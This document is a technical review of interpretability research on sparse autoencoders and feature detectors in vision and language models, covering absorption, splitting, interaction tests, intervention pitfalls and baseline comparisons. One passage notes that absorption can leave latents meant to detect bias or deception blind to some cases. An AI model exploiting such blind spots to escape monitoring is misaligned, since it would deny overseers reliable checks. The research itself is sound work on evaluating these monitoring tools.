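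The same study gives reason for caution about whether a cleaner curve causes better line breaks. Todd and colleagues also tested questions about months, such as which month comes four months after June, where the ideal shape was a set of circles. Training the circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%. Training must therefore have changed something outside the circles. Copying in a better curve didn't reproduce the gains on line breaks either.

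### Curve detectors and the gaps between them

The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 use the same kind of code for orientation, with overlapping responses but some gaps between the neurons.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers and tested the resulting latents on the drawn curves that the Circuits team had used. Some closely matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps. The network already carried this information in combinations of neurons, so researchers who looked at one neuron at a time had missed it.

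Gorton also looked at a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that responded to both. A stronger penalty on active latents weakened the shared latent and strengthened the other two, which suggests that the shared latent was partly a product of the training settings. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples.

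Fel and colleagues replaced single directions with blocks. For example, their curve block stays active whatever the curve's orientation. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but all the coordinates within an active block can vary freely.

One test used artificial data made by adding up a few shapes, such as circles and spheres, so the correct answer was known. The blocks recovered each shape with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, scored the same way, reached only about 0.53 because it divided each shape among several latents.

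One comparison of the methods, on the newer vision model DINOv3, measured how many bits each needs to describe an activation. Naming which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits. If each block had three directions and all 3,000 were treated as separate latents, naming the 30 active ones would take about 239 bits. A full comparison must also count the values, the remaining error and the size of the dictionary, and by that measure blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

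### Ten features or one curve?

The character-count latents are reasonable candidates for real units. Gurnee and colleagues trained dictionaries of three different sizes and found latents with very similar ranges in each, including the gradual widening. If the boundaries between latents were arbitrary, a larger dictionary might have cut the same curve into more, narrower pieces. The researchers did find some splitting by line width, however. Of three latents active at about 20 to 45 characters, one responds at all line widths, one responds more strongly on wide lines, and one responds more strongly near the end of a line.

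A boundary head is simpler to describe with curves, as one rotation, than with latents, which require a separate interaction for every pair of count latent and width latent. The curve also helped Gurnee and colleagues correctly predict that there was more than one boundary head. After finding the first, they reasoned that a single head could not add enough curvature to its output, and they then found others.

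The interventions don't favour either the ten latents or the curve, because the substitution experiments changed the activations within six dimensions that both describe. The curve also treats the spaces between latents as part of the representation, and the image results help to separate the two descriptions on this point. The curve block in InceptionV1 covers the gaps between the ten neurons, which favours one continuous feature over a list of ten, although a different, longer list of latents could also cover them.

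In practice, researchers needed the latents to find the curve. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes alone and made little progress, because they didn't know that the model represents line width separately from the count, or that it does so only at line breaks. But dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the team could tell them apart only by testing them on texts of controlled width. T-Tech likewise found that automatic descriptions of its latents often missed their role in tracking position.

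The curve is also easiest to find when the quantity is known in advance and simple to vary, like a character count or an angle. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing "aluminum" as the next word, Gurnee and colleagues used only latents. Blocks could find curves without a known quantity, but Fel and colleagues expect current blocks to fit language and video poorly.

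## Is the specificity in the network or in the tool that finds it?

Gurnee and colleagues found similar character-count latents in dictionaries of three sizes, which suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku itself divides the count in roughly the way these latents do. Other latents depend heavily on how researchers train the dictionary, because the penalty on active latents can favour narrow ones even if the network has only broad features.

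### The price of a red triangle

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with one direction for each of three colours and three shapes. Its activation vector for a red triangle is the sum of the "red" and "triangle" directions. A dictionary of six latents can reconstruct every coloured shape with two latents active each time, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one active latent. Replacing "red" and "triangle" with "red triangle" is called feature composition.

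Suppose that all the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, and that the penalty is 0.3 for each active latent. Using one combined latent instead of two separate ones then lowers the penalty from 0.6 to 0.3. Some autoencoders instead penalise the sum of the activations. The combined latent still has the lower penalty, because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides.

| Dictionary | Latents needed | Active on a red triangle | Cost at 0.3 per active latent | Cost at 0.3 × sum of activations |
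|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the penalty alone decides between them. It doesn't count how many latents the dictionary contains.

The number of latents is fixed in advance, though, so a combined latent takes a place that another feature could have had. Suppose the six-latent dictionary has one spare place. A "red triangle" latent would reduce the loss by 0.3 on every red triangle. A latent for an unrelated feature of strength 1, which the dictionary currently misses, would remove an error of 1 and add a penalty of 0.3, reducing the loss by 0.7 each time the feature occurs. The combined latent therefore reduces the total loss more if red triangles are more than 7/3 times as common as the unrelated feature. If the nine combinations are equally likely, this is true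 for any such feature that occurs in fewer than about one in 21 images. The dictionary would then contain a "red triangle" latent even though colour and shape are independent in the data.

### Where the conjunction happens

The combined latent fires only on red triangles, like the AND neurons described earlier, but the network in this example only added two vectors. The latent's direction has a dot product of 0.71 with the vector for a red square and 1.41 with the vector for a red triangle, and the autoencoder separates them with a threshold between those values.

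A second network might contain a neuron that computes ReLU(red + triangle − 1) and writes the result in a new direction. With red along the first coordinate and triangle along the second, the first network produces (1, 1, 0) on a red triangle and the second produces (1, 1, 1). An autoencoder could give both networks a latent that fires on the same pictures. Only the second network has computed a conjunction, which later layers can read with a weighted sum. To tell the two networks apart, researchers need to test for an interaction, meaning that the effect of both features together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

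The source of the specificity is clearer for some latents in earlier sections than for others. Claude 3.5 Haiku must use a nonlinearity to find the last digit of a sum, but the boundaries of the 6-plus-9 latent may still come partly from the transcoder. The preeclampsia latents are harder to judge, because we would expect their unequal inputs if the network had computed a diagnosis, but also if each latent only grouped findings that often appear in the same medical text.

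### Splitting

A broad latent often splits into narrower ones when the dictionary is larger. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes how one latent for punctuation marks can become separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

Suppose that every punctuation mark produces a shared part of strength 1 and a perpendicular part of its own of strength 0.5, and that a dictionary is scored by its squared error plus a penalty of 0.3 for each active latent. On a comma, a single "punctuation" latent leaves an error of 0.25, for a total of 0.55. Adding a second latent for the comma's own part removes the error but raises the total to 0.60. A single latent that points along the whole comma vector leaves no error, for a total of 0.30. Given enough latents, the dictionary with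 the lowest total has one for each mark, even if the next layer of the network uses only the shared part.

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had two latents for words starting with L, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. They point out that such latents are easy to identify and that either level of detail may be useful. Splitting causes more trouble when researchers want to trace a general step. It could explain why Ameisen and colleagues found no latent shared by all twelve of their "during" prompts, even if the model itself has a general "during" feature.

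### When a broad latent is cheaper

The sparsity penalty can also favour the broad latent. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for this. In its setup, a parent concept such as fruit has children such as apple, banana and pear. Each child's vector is a shared direction of length 1 plus a part of its own of length α, and all these parts are perpendicular. If k children are present at once, the activation vector is the sum of their vectors.

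One code uses a latent for each child. It reconstructs the vector exactly and costs λk, where λ is the penalty per active latent. The other uses a single parent latent with activation k. It costs λ, but it leaves out every child's own part, which adds an error of α²k. The parent is cheaper when λ + α²k < λk, which rearranges to

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

The table shows the two costs for α = 0.5 and λ = 0.3.

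| Children present (k) | Cost with child latents | Cost with the parent latent | λ above which the parent is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | none |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 0.28 |

The first row is the punctuation example. A token is a comma or a question mark but not both, so k is 1 and the parent latent never gives a lower loss than the child latents, however large the penalty is. This is probably the usual case for most families of words at the word itself.

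The algebra is correct, but it compares only two ways of coding the vector. Zhang and colleagues also consider mixtures of a parent latent and latents for some of the children's own parts, and show that no such mixture beats both pure codes. They don't consider composition, where one latent represents several children together. A latent for "apple and banana together" would reconstruct that pair exactly with a loss of λ, which is lower than the loss of either code for any λ. Ten fruits form only 45 pairs, so a large dictionary has room for a latent for each. The formula therefore applies when the dictionary is too small for combinations, or when the members of a family occur together in too many different ways.

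They tested the formula on artificial data with 30 combinations of settings, and the predicted switch was always within 15% of the observed one. This was expected because the test compared the same two costs. Better evidence comes from autoencoders they trained on such data, which switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, they measured how much better the dictionary matched parent directions than child directions. On held-out word families, this gap followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. However, they developed this measure after finding that family size dominated the one they had preregistered.

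### A latent with holes in it

Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that a parent latent replaces its children. Chanin and colleagues, who introduced the term, use it in the opposite and more common sense, in which a general latent stops firing on some of its cases because a narrower latent fires there in its place.

In one dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent appears to detect words that start with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", where a latent specific to variants of "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's direction includes a component for starting with S that is about a fifth as large as the general latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so the two contribute about the same amount of that component.

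When the model was asked for the first letter of "short", removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect of removing any single latent. Once the starts-with-S component of that latent was taken out, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. A linear probe also detected that "short" starts with S. So the information is present in the network, and the exception comes from the dictionary.

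"A is for Absorption" uses artificial data built from four known features to show that the training objective causes feature absorption. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one of the rare features could occur only together with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the rare feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction.

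The parent feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, and each has strength 1. Without absorption, the activations add up to an average of 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 per input. With complete absorption, the child latent alone represents both features when they occur together, and the average falls to 0.25 according to the proof. This assumes that the child latent's output direction can grow longer than 1. If its length has to stay at 1, the average is 0.27, still below 0.30. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

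Absorption can also be partial. When the child occurred with the parent only 95% of the time, the parent latent still fired on their shared inputs, but at 0.67 instead of 1. The latent's strength is then a misleading measure of the feature's strength.

For the language models, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. Among words whose first letter the probe identified correctly, it is the share on which every latent for that letter was inactive and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, which have the most specific latents. The true extent is probably greater, because the measure misses partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once. The measure also works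 only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because in later layers the model has already moved the spelling information to another token.

### No single right dictionary

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a network's true features. Leask and colleagues tested whether such a list could be complete and whether its entries could be indivisible.

One test of completeness added the latents of a 1,536-entry dictionary for GPT-2 small, one at a time, to a 768-entry dictionary. The 657 latents that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", tended to improve its reconstruction. Latents that resembled existing ones tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. A larger dictionary therefore adds new information and divides up the old information differently. The error kept falling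 up to 98,304 latents, the largest size tested, so none of the dictionaries was complete.

Researchers tested whether latents are indivisible by training a second autoencoder on the output directions of 49,152 latents from the first. The second autoencoder rewrote each direction as a sum of about four entries from a much smaller set of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for science, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the entries picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

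The small set explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The other 45% could be error or could include parts specific to each latent. So "Einstein" is not an indivisible unit, but this test can't show that the network represents Einstein only as the sum of those broader properties.

### Narrow latents in an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies of these models with random weights, and on the original models as they were before training. For each autoencoder, another language model described 100 latents, then used each description to judge which of the marked words in a text had activated that latent.

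The descriptions worked about equally well for the trained and random versions of the larger models, but better for the trained versions of the smallest models. Scores fell close to chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so the model couldn't recognise the same word twice.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because text is already sparse. Any given word is rare, and a random network still turns it into similar vectors each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent that fires only on that word, even though training has not built anything in the network. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks either preserve the sparse structure of their input or add to it, but leave open which.

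They also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew with depth, while in random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few words. A single-word latent, however precise, is therefore poor evidence of learned computation. A latent deep in the network that responds to many different words with a shared meaning is better evidence, although the standard scores do not favor it over a single-word latent.

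### Dictionaries with levels

Most of the remedies try to make a general latent reduce the training loss by more than the penalty for using it. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, has to reconstruct the activation vector several times, using only its first few latents, then a larger group, and eventually the whole dictionary. Suppose the smallest group contains a latent for words starting with S but none for "short". If the S latent stays silent on "short", it avoids a penalty of 0.3 but adds an error of 1 to the smallest reconstruction, so training no longer favors leaving it silent.

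Martin-Linares and Ling report that Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had substantially less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. The dictionaries' reconstruction was competitive, although *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists poorer reconstruction as the method's weakness. The latents also vary between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling retrained a dictionary of about 65,000 latents seven times, each time keeping the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions, and 197 were kept in both of the last two rounds.

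Other designs build the hierarchy into the dictionary. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), each latent can have a parent, and it can fire only when the parent does. Cao and colleagues found that this rule alone still allows unrelated pairs. One latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", had a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent was weakly active on those words. A latent that fires on 20% of all tokens can meet the rule as the parent of almost any other latent. Cao and colleagues therefore also train the parent and child to reconstruct the child's concept together. They report that the resulting dictionaries match or beat other designs on absorption and splitting, and contain many more sensible parent-child pairs.

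In a tree, each feature has only one parent, so "red triangle" would have to belong to "red" or to "triangle". Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, allow several parents, but accept a child only if it reduces the reconstruction error beyond what its parents achieve together. A latent that merely adds "red" to "triangle" fails this condition, since the two parents already reconstruct the vector. In artificial data with a known structure, the method recovered every set of parents exactly. Meeting the condition doesn't prove that the network computes a conjunction, because the child's extra part could be a third feature that tends to accompany the other two.

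Jin and colleagues keep an ordinary dictionary and change the penalty. For each latent, they square its activations over a batch of inputs, add them up and take the square root. For each pair of similar latents, they then add the two results and multiply the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the latents' output directions.

| | Ordinary penalty (sum of activations) | Sum of the two square roots | After multiplying by similarity |
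|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 30.0 | 7.24 | 0 |
| One third absorbed | 28.6 | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| Complete absorption | 27.1 | 7.63 | 3.82 |

The ordinary penalty is lowest with complete absorption. With the square roots, complete absorption is penalised more than none, but the penalty is still lowest when a third is absorbed. The similarity factor removes the remaining incentive in this example because it is zero for perpendicular directions. Jin and colleagues' formal guarantee covers only the square roots, and only above a minimum degree of absorption. They report that 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained dictionaries met that condition.

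Training may not fix everything. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a group of ReLU latents that must all fire together can only pick out a region without dents or holes. If commas lie in the middle of the other punctuation marks, no such group can select every punctuation mark except commas. The paper also treats any set of inputs as a concept, so "starts with S, except short" is as valid a concept as "starts with S". On that view, the complaint about absorption is that the dictionary's concepts don't match ours.

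### What imperfect latents are good for

Leask and colleagues still consider the method useful, but conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size to suit the task. Martin-Linares and Ling think its clearest advantage is finding structure without labelled examples. When labels exist, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations often do as well or better. Gurnee and colleagues' work on line breaks fits this, since their probes became useful only after they had learned from latents what to look for.

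Some latents that looked like artefacts have turned out to be informative. Several studies found latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and a few that fire on more than half, which seems to defeat the purpose of a sparse dictionary. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these latents reflect real computations. It classifies some as tracking a token's position, and other researchers had already found positional features in language models by different methods.

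Composition and splitting don't invalidate the intervention experiments. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, the model's answer changed, whether or not each latent is a bundle of simpler features. But the experiment can't settle whether the network uses the bundle as a single unit.

Absorption is a more serious problem for monitoring. Chanin and colleagues give the example of using latents to detect bias or deception. A latent could look perfect on the texts that activate it most and still fail to activate on some cases it should catch, as the S latent does on "short". Looking at those texts would never reveal this, so researchers also have to test the latent on cases chosen without using it.

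## How can the claim that a detector is specific be tested?

Calling a unit "a car detector built from wheels and windows" makes three claims: that it responds to cars and little else, that it does so by combining wheel and window features, and that the network uses the result. Each claim can be true without the others, so each needs its own test. For example, the "red triangle" latent fires only on red triangles, although the underlying network only added two vectors.

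### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a unit's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the target cases on which it fires. Suppose X occurs on 1 token in 10,000, and a unit fires on 90% of X and on 0.1% of everything else. A million tokens contain 100 cases of X, and the unit fires on 90 of them. It also fires on about 1,000 of the other 999,900 tokens. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is about 8%. If the 90 correct firings are also the strongest, someone who looks at the top 20 examples will see only X.

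The same unit would have almost perfect precision on a test set with equal numbers of X and non-X examples, because precision depends on how common X is.

| Share of tokens that are X | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 8% |

Raising the cut-off for "active" increases precision but lowers recall, so researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct firings, FP false alarms and FN missed cases. This unit's F1 is 0.15. It would be 0.63 at a higher cut-off where the unit fired on 50% of X but on only 0.001% of the rest.

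To estimate precision, you have to sample firings at every strength, label them, and weight each strength range by how many firings it contains. The Circuits team did something similar for a curve detector, but weighted each firing by its strength. That gives a higher figure than counting firings if strong firings are correct more often than weak ones.

Precision and recall together can also indicate whether a latent's label is too broad or too narrow. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. They note that a latent with high precision and low recall probably represents something narrower than the tag, while low precision and high recall suggest something broader. For example, a latent for Major League Baseball would activate almost only on posts tagged "baseball" but would miss posts about other leagues. Some apparent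 false alarms are due to missing tags, since a user who mentions Europe in passing may not tag the post "Europe".

### Strong examples that mislead

The examples that activate a detector most strongly may show different patterns in different datasets. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined single neurons in BERT, an early language model, by finding the sentences that activated them most. For neuron 221, the top sentences in one dataset shared a clear pattern, but those from a Wikipedia-based dataset shared a different one, and those from a collection of books a third. Many other neurons behaved similarly, as did directions, which are combinations of neurons. The paper recommends using several datasets.

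Artificial images that maximise a unit's response can mislead too. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) repeats Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random noise, which looks like television static. A search for the neuron's "optimal" input may produce a plain grey square instead.

### Cases that a latent misses

Recall is harder to measure than precision. If X occurs on 1 token in 10,000, you would have to read about a million random tokens to find 100 cases.

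Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a language model to write test texts. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activated it, asked the model for ten similar texts, and measured the share of new texts that also activated it. They tested a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

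The generated texts might have been poor imitations, so human judges compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave real examples the same rating 83% of the time, so the misses seem to be genuine. The figure of 6% for interpretable latents with low scores may be an underestimate, because the researchers first excluded rare latents and those that stopped firing when the text was shortened. Only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled latents remained, and these were probably simpler than average. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider in all seven designs tested, and absorption is one possible cause.

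Researchers know which features artificial data contains, so they can check a detector against them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) pairs each latent with the artificial feature it matches best and computes precision, recall and F1. For real networks, researchers don't have a list of the true features, so they have to use labels that people or other models supply.

Concept labels seem to be worth the effort. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared several scores on annotated photographs of birds and everyday scenes, applying each score to trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. Scores that matched latents to the annotated concepts fell sharply without training. A score called MS hardly changed, and another, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

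### Testing for an interaction

To test whether a unit combines A and B, you need its response in four cases, and the interaction is

f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

| Kind of unit | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Plain sum | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

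All three units respond equally strongly when A and B are both present. If A and B usually occur together in the data, the examples that activate each unit most strongly will look the same for all three. Researchers therefore often have to create examples that contain only one of them, such as a drawing of a wheel without a window.

The claim that a detector is specific is easy to test in arithmetic, because researchers can try every combination of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each latent's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots led them to correct several labels that they had assigned from ordinary text. They had labeled one 6-plus-9 latent a detector of sums ending in 5, because the numbers that came next in the text ended in 5, but such a detector would also fire on 7 + 8.

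The interaction depends on where you measure the response. Before its threshold, the red-triangle latent only adds up the evidence for red and for triangle, so the interaction is zero. After the threshold, the responses are 0, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the interaction is 1.41, but it comes from the autoencoder. Testing whether the network computes a conjunction requires measuring its activations before the autoencoder applies its threshold. For one of the network's own neurons, the right place to measure is after the ReLU, because that threshold is part of the network.

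A positive interaction doesn't show which parts of the network supply A and B. A unit could respond to wheels together with windows because it reads a detector for vehicle outlines. The next step is to present A and B together and remove each supposed input inside the network in turn. Removing either input should lower the response from 0.9 to 0.1 in the table's first row, and from 0.9 to 0.45 in the second. In the third row, removing one input changes nothing, so you would have to remove both to see that they matter. Removing an unrelated input of similar strength provides a control.

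### Intervening on the network

A unit can respond only to X without affecting the network's output. Researchers test its influence by ablation, substitution or steering. Ablation sets the unit to zero or to its average, which shows whether the output depends on it. Substitution gives the unit the value it had on a different input. This can also test what the unit represents, as when replacing a representation of Texas with one of California made the network output "Sacramento". Steering fixes the unit at a high value or adds its direction to the activations.

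Controls show whether any disturbance of similar size would have had the same effect. In an experiment with rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues did this by varying where they intervened. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers suppressed these latents and activated one for "green", intervening at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break, whereas a general disruption could also have changed it from other positions.

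Random controls can score about as well as trained sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the latents' directions or their activation patterns at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. They scored slightly lower on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting labelled concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72). A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that training found the right latent, unless a partly random autoencoder fails the same test.

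### Activations that never occur

A unit that always outputs 5 carries no information about the input, but later layers may depend on that constant. Setting the unit to zero could severely damage the network's output, while replacing it with its average would change nothing. Ablation to zero can therefore make an uninformative unit look essential.

Steering, which Jørgensen and Hansen call "controlled damage", often uses values even further from normal. Transcoder latents are never negative, yet Ameisen and colleagues often had to set them to negative multiples of their usual activation to change the model's answer. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism and so must be exaggerated to have an effect.

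Substituting only part of an activation vector can also create a combination that the network never produces. Suppose the first of two coordinates is 1 for French text and −1 for other text, and the second is always 0. The next layer reads only the second coordinate, so it doesn't use the language signal. Substituting the whole vector from a non-French text turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0), which leaves the next layer's input the same. But substituting only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) subtracts 1 from both coordinates and gives (0, −1). This changes the next layer's input, so the diagonal looks like a language feature that the network uses.

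*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and demonstrates it in two realistic settings. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) accepts that such cases occur but argues that they aren't a problem, since they are facts about distributed representations and ordinary substitutions produce them too. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a good explanation. The example above doesn't support the claim that the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs, and substituting the whole vector exposes the problem.

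### Parts that compensate

Ablation can also miss a unit that matters. Suppose a main unit outputs 1 on X, and a backup unit computes ReLU(1 − main). Normally the backup outputs 0 and their sum is 1. If you set the main unit to zero, the backup outputs 1 and the sum is still 1, so the ablation has no effect even though the main unit normally produces the whole output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues that found such dormant backups in large language models.

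You can prevent compensation by holding the backup at its normal value, but if you hold too much of the network fixed, the experiment can no longer show that your account is wrong.

### Agreement guaranteed by construction

In constrained patching, Lindsey and colleagues change a latent's activation, calculate the changed MLP outputs for every layer up to a chosen intervention layer, and hold those outputs fixed while the model runs. They also keep the attention patterns at their original values.

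Suppose latent A has an activation of 3 and connects to latent B with a weight of 1. If B reads from a layer before the intervention layer, nothing else can respond to a change in A, so setting A to −3 lowers B's input by 6, as the attribution graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues say that this agreement is guaranteed and the test trivial. Ameisen and colleagues write that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct connections.

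The informative results are the indirect ones, such as when A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, because the graph could be wrong about those steps in the real model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents, and part of that drop may have followed from the method, but the change in the answer did not. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. However, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect.

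Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on 20 prompts. They ablated each latent in the graph and compared the effect on later latents with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. Some of that agreement may arise because they held MLP outputs fixed over the first few layers.

A stricter test compared the effects of making the same change to the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for steps a few layers apart than for long chains.

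### Sparse latents against simple baselines

If a latent is a good detector for X, it should detect X about as well as a simple classifier does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of both kinds on two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published labels of latents, 500 for each of four places in the models. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. The texts without the concept included difficult ones that used a related word in another sense. A further test scored how well each method made the model include the concept in its answers while staying fluent and following instructions.

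| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The concepts were the latents' own labels, so a detection score of 0.695 suggests that many labels were wrong or too vague. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the score to 0.917, which means that the dictionary usually contained a good detector with a different label. Even so, a classifier that only counted words did about as well. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same on unbalanced data, where only about 1% of the texts contained the concept.

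Good detection also didn't guarantee good steering. The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the poorly labelled latents. A probe can find a direction that accompanies X but that the network doesn't use.

Jørgensen and Hansen dispute part of this result. They matched latents to Stack Exchange tags and found that the selected ones steered Gemma 2 9B nearly as well as LoRA, a method of light retraining, had in Wu and colleagues' tests, though prompting was still better. Latents selected only because they fired on the right posts steered about as well as those also selected for a strong effect on the output. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from the labels available, and the labels were simpler, which also improved the results of prompting. Their work shows that dictionaries contain some latents that are both specific and influential, but not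 that a typical latent is.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents help a researcher who already has ordinary classifiers. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, they chose the best method on one part of the data and tested it on another, once with latent-based classifiers among the options and once without. With plenty of data, a latent-based classifier was chosen for 14 tasks, but adding them to the options slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also gave no average gain with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

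Latents also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, the latents had to detect the phrase "living room" in test texts that included other languages. The eight latents that best separated the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects related to scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant latent improved the AUC by 0.024, so some of the failure came from latents that only happened to match the concept in the training examples.

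*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) attributes autoencoders' weaker detection results partly to their training objective, which is to reconstruct activations, whereas a classifier is trained on the concept itself. Like Martin-Linares and Ling, it considers latents more promising for finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance. These benchmarks measure how useful latents are more than whether a particular latent is specific, because a latent can have high precision and still lose to a classifier that catches more cases.

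### Removing selective units

Researchers working on image classifiers have argued for years about whether selective units matter. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measures selectivity with the index

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's average response to its preferred class and μ_rest its average response to all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on beds and 0.1 elsewhere scores 0.8. The paper suggests that highly selective units may even harm performance.

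The index does not measure how informative a unit is. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes. A unit that always outputs 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest scores about 0.33 but provides one bit of information about each image's class. A unit that fires on only one class scores 1 but provides about 0.011 bits on average, because it rarely fires. Removing this second unit should hardly change overall accuracy, even if it is a perfect detector that the network uses.

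*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a unit selective for beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on places with beds dropped sharply. If every class has the same number of test images, a 60-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.16 points. To test whether the network uses a specific unit, you therefore have to measure accuracy separately on the cases the unit is supposed to detect and on the rest.

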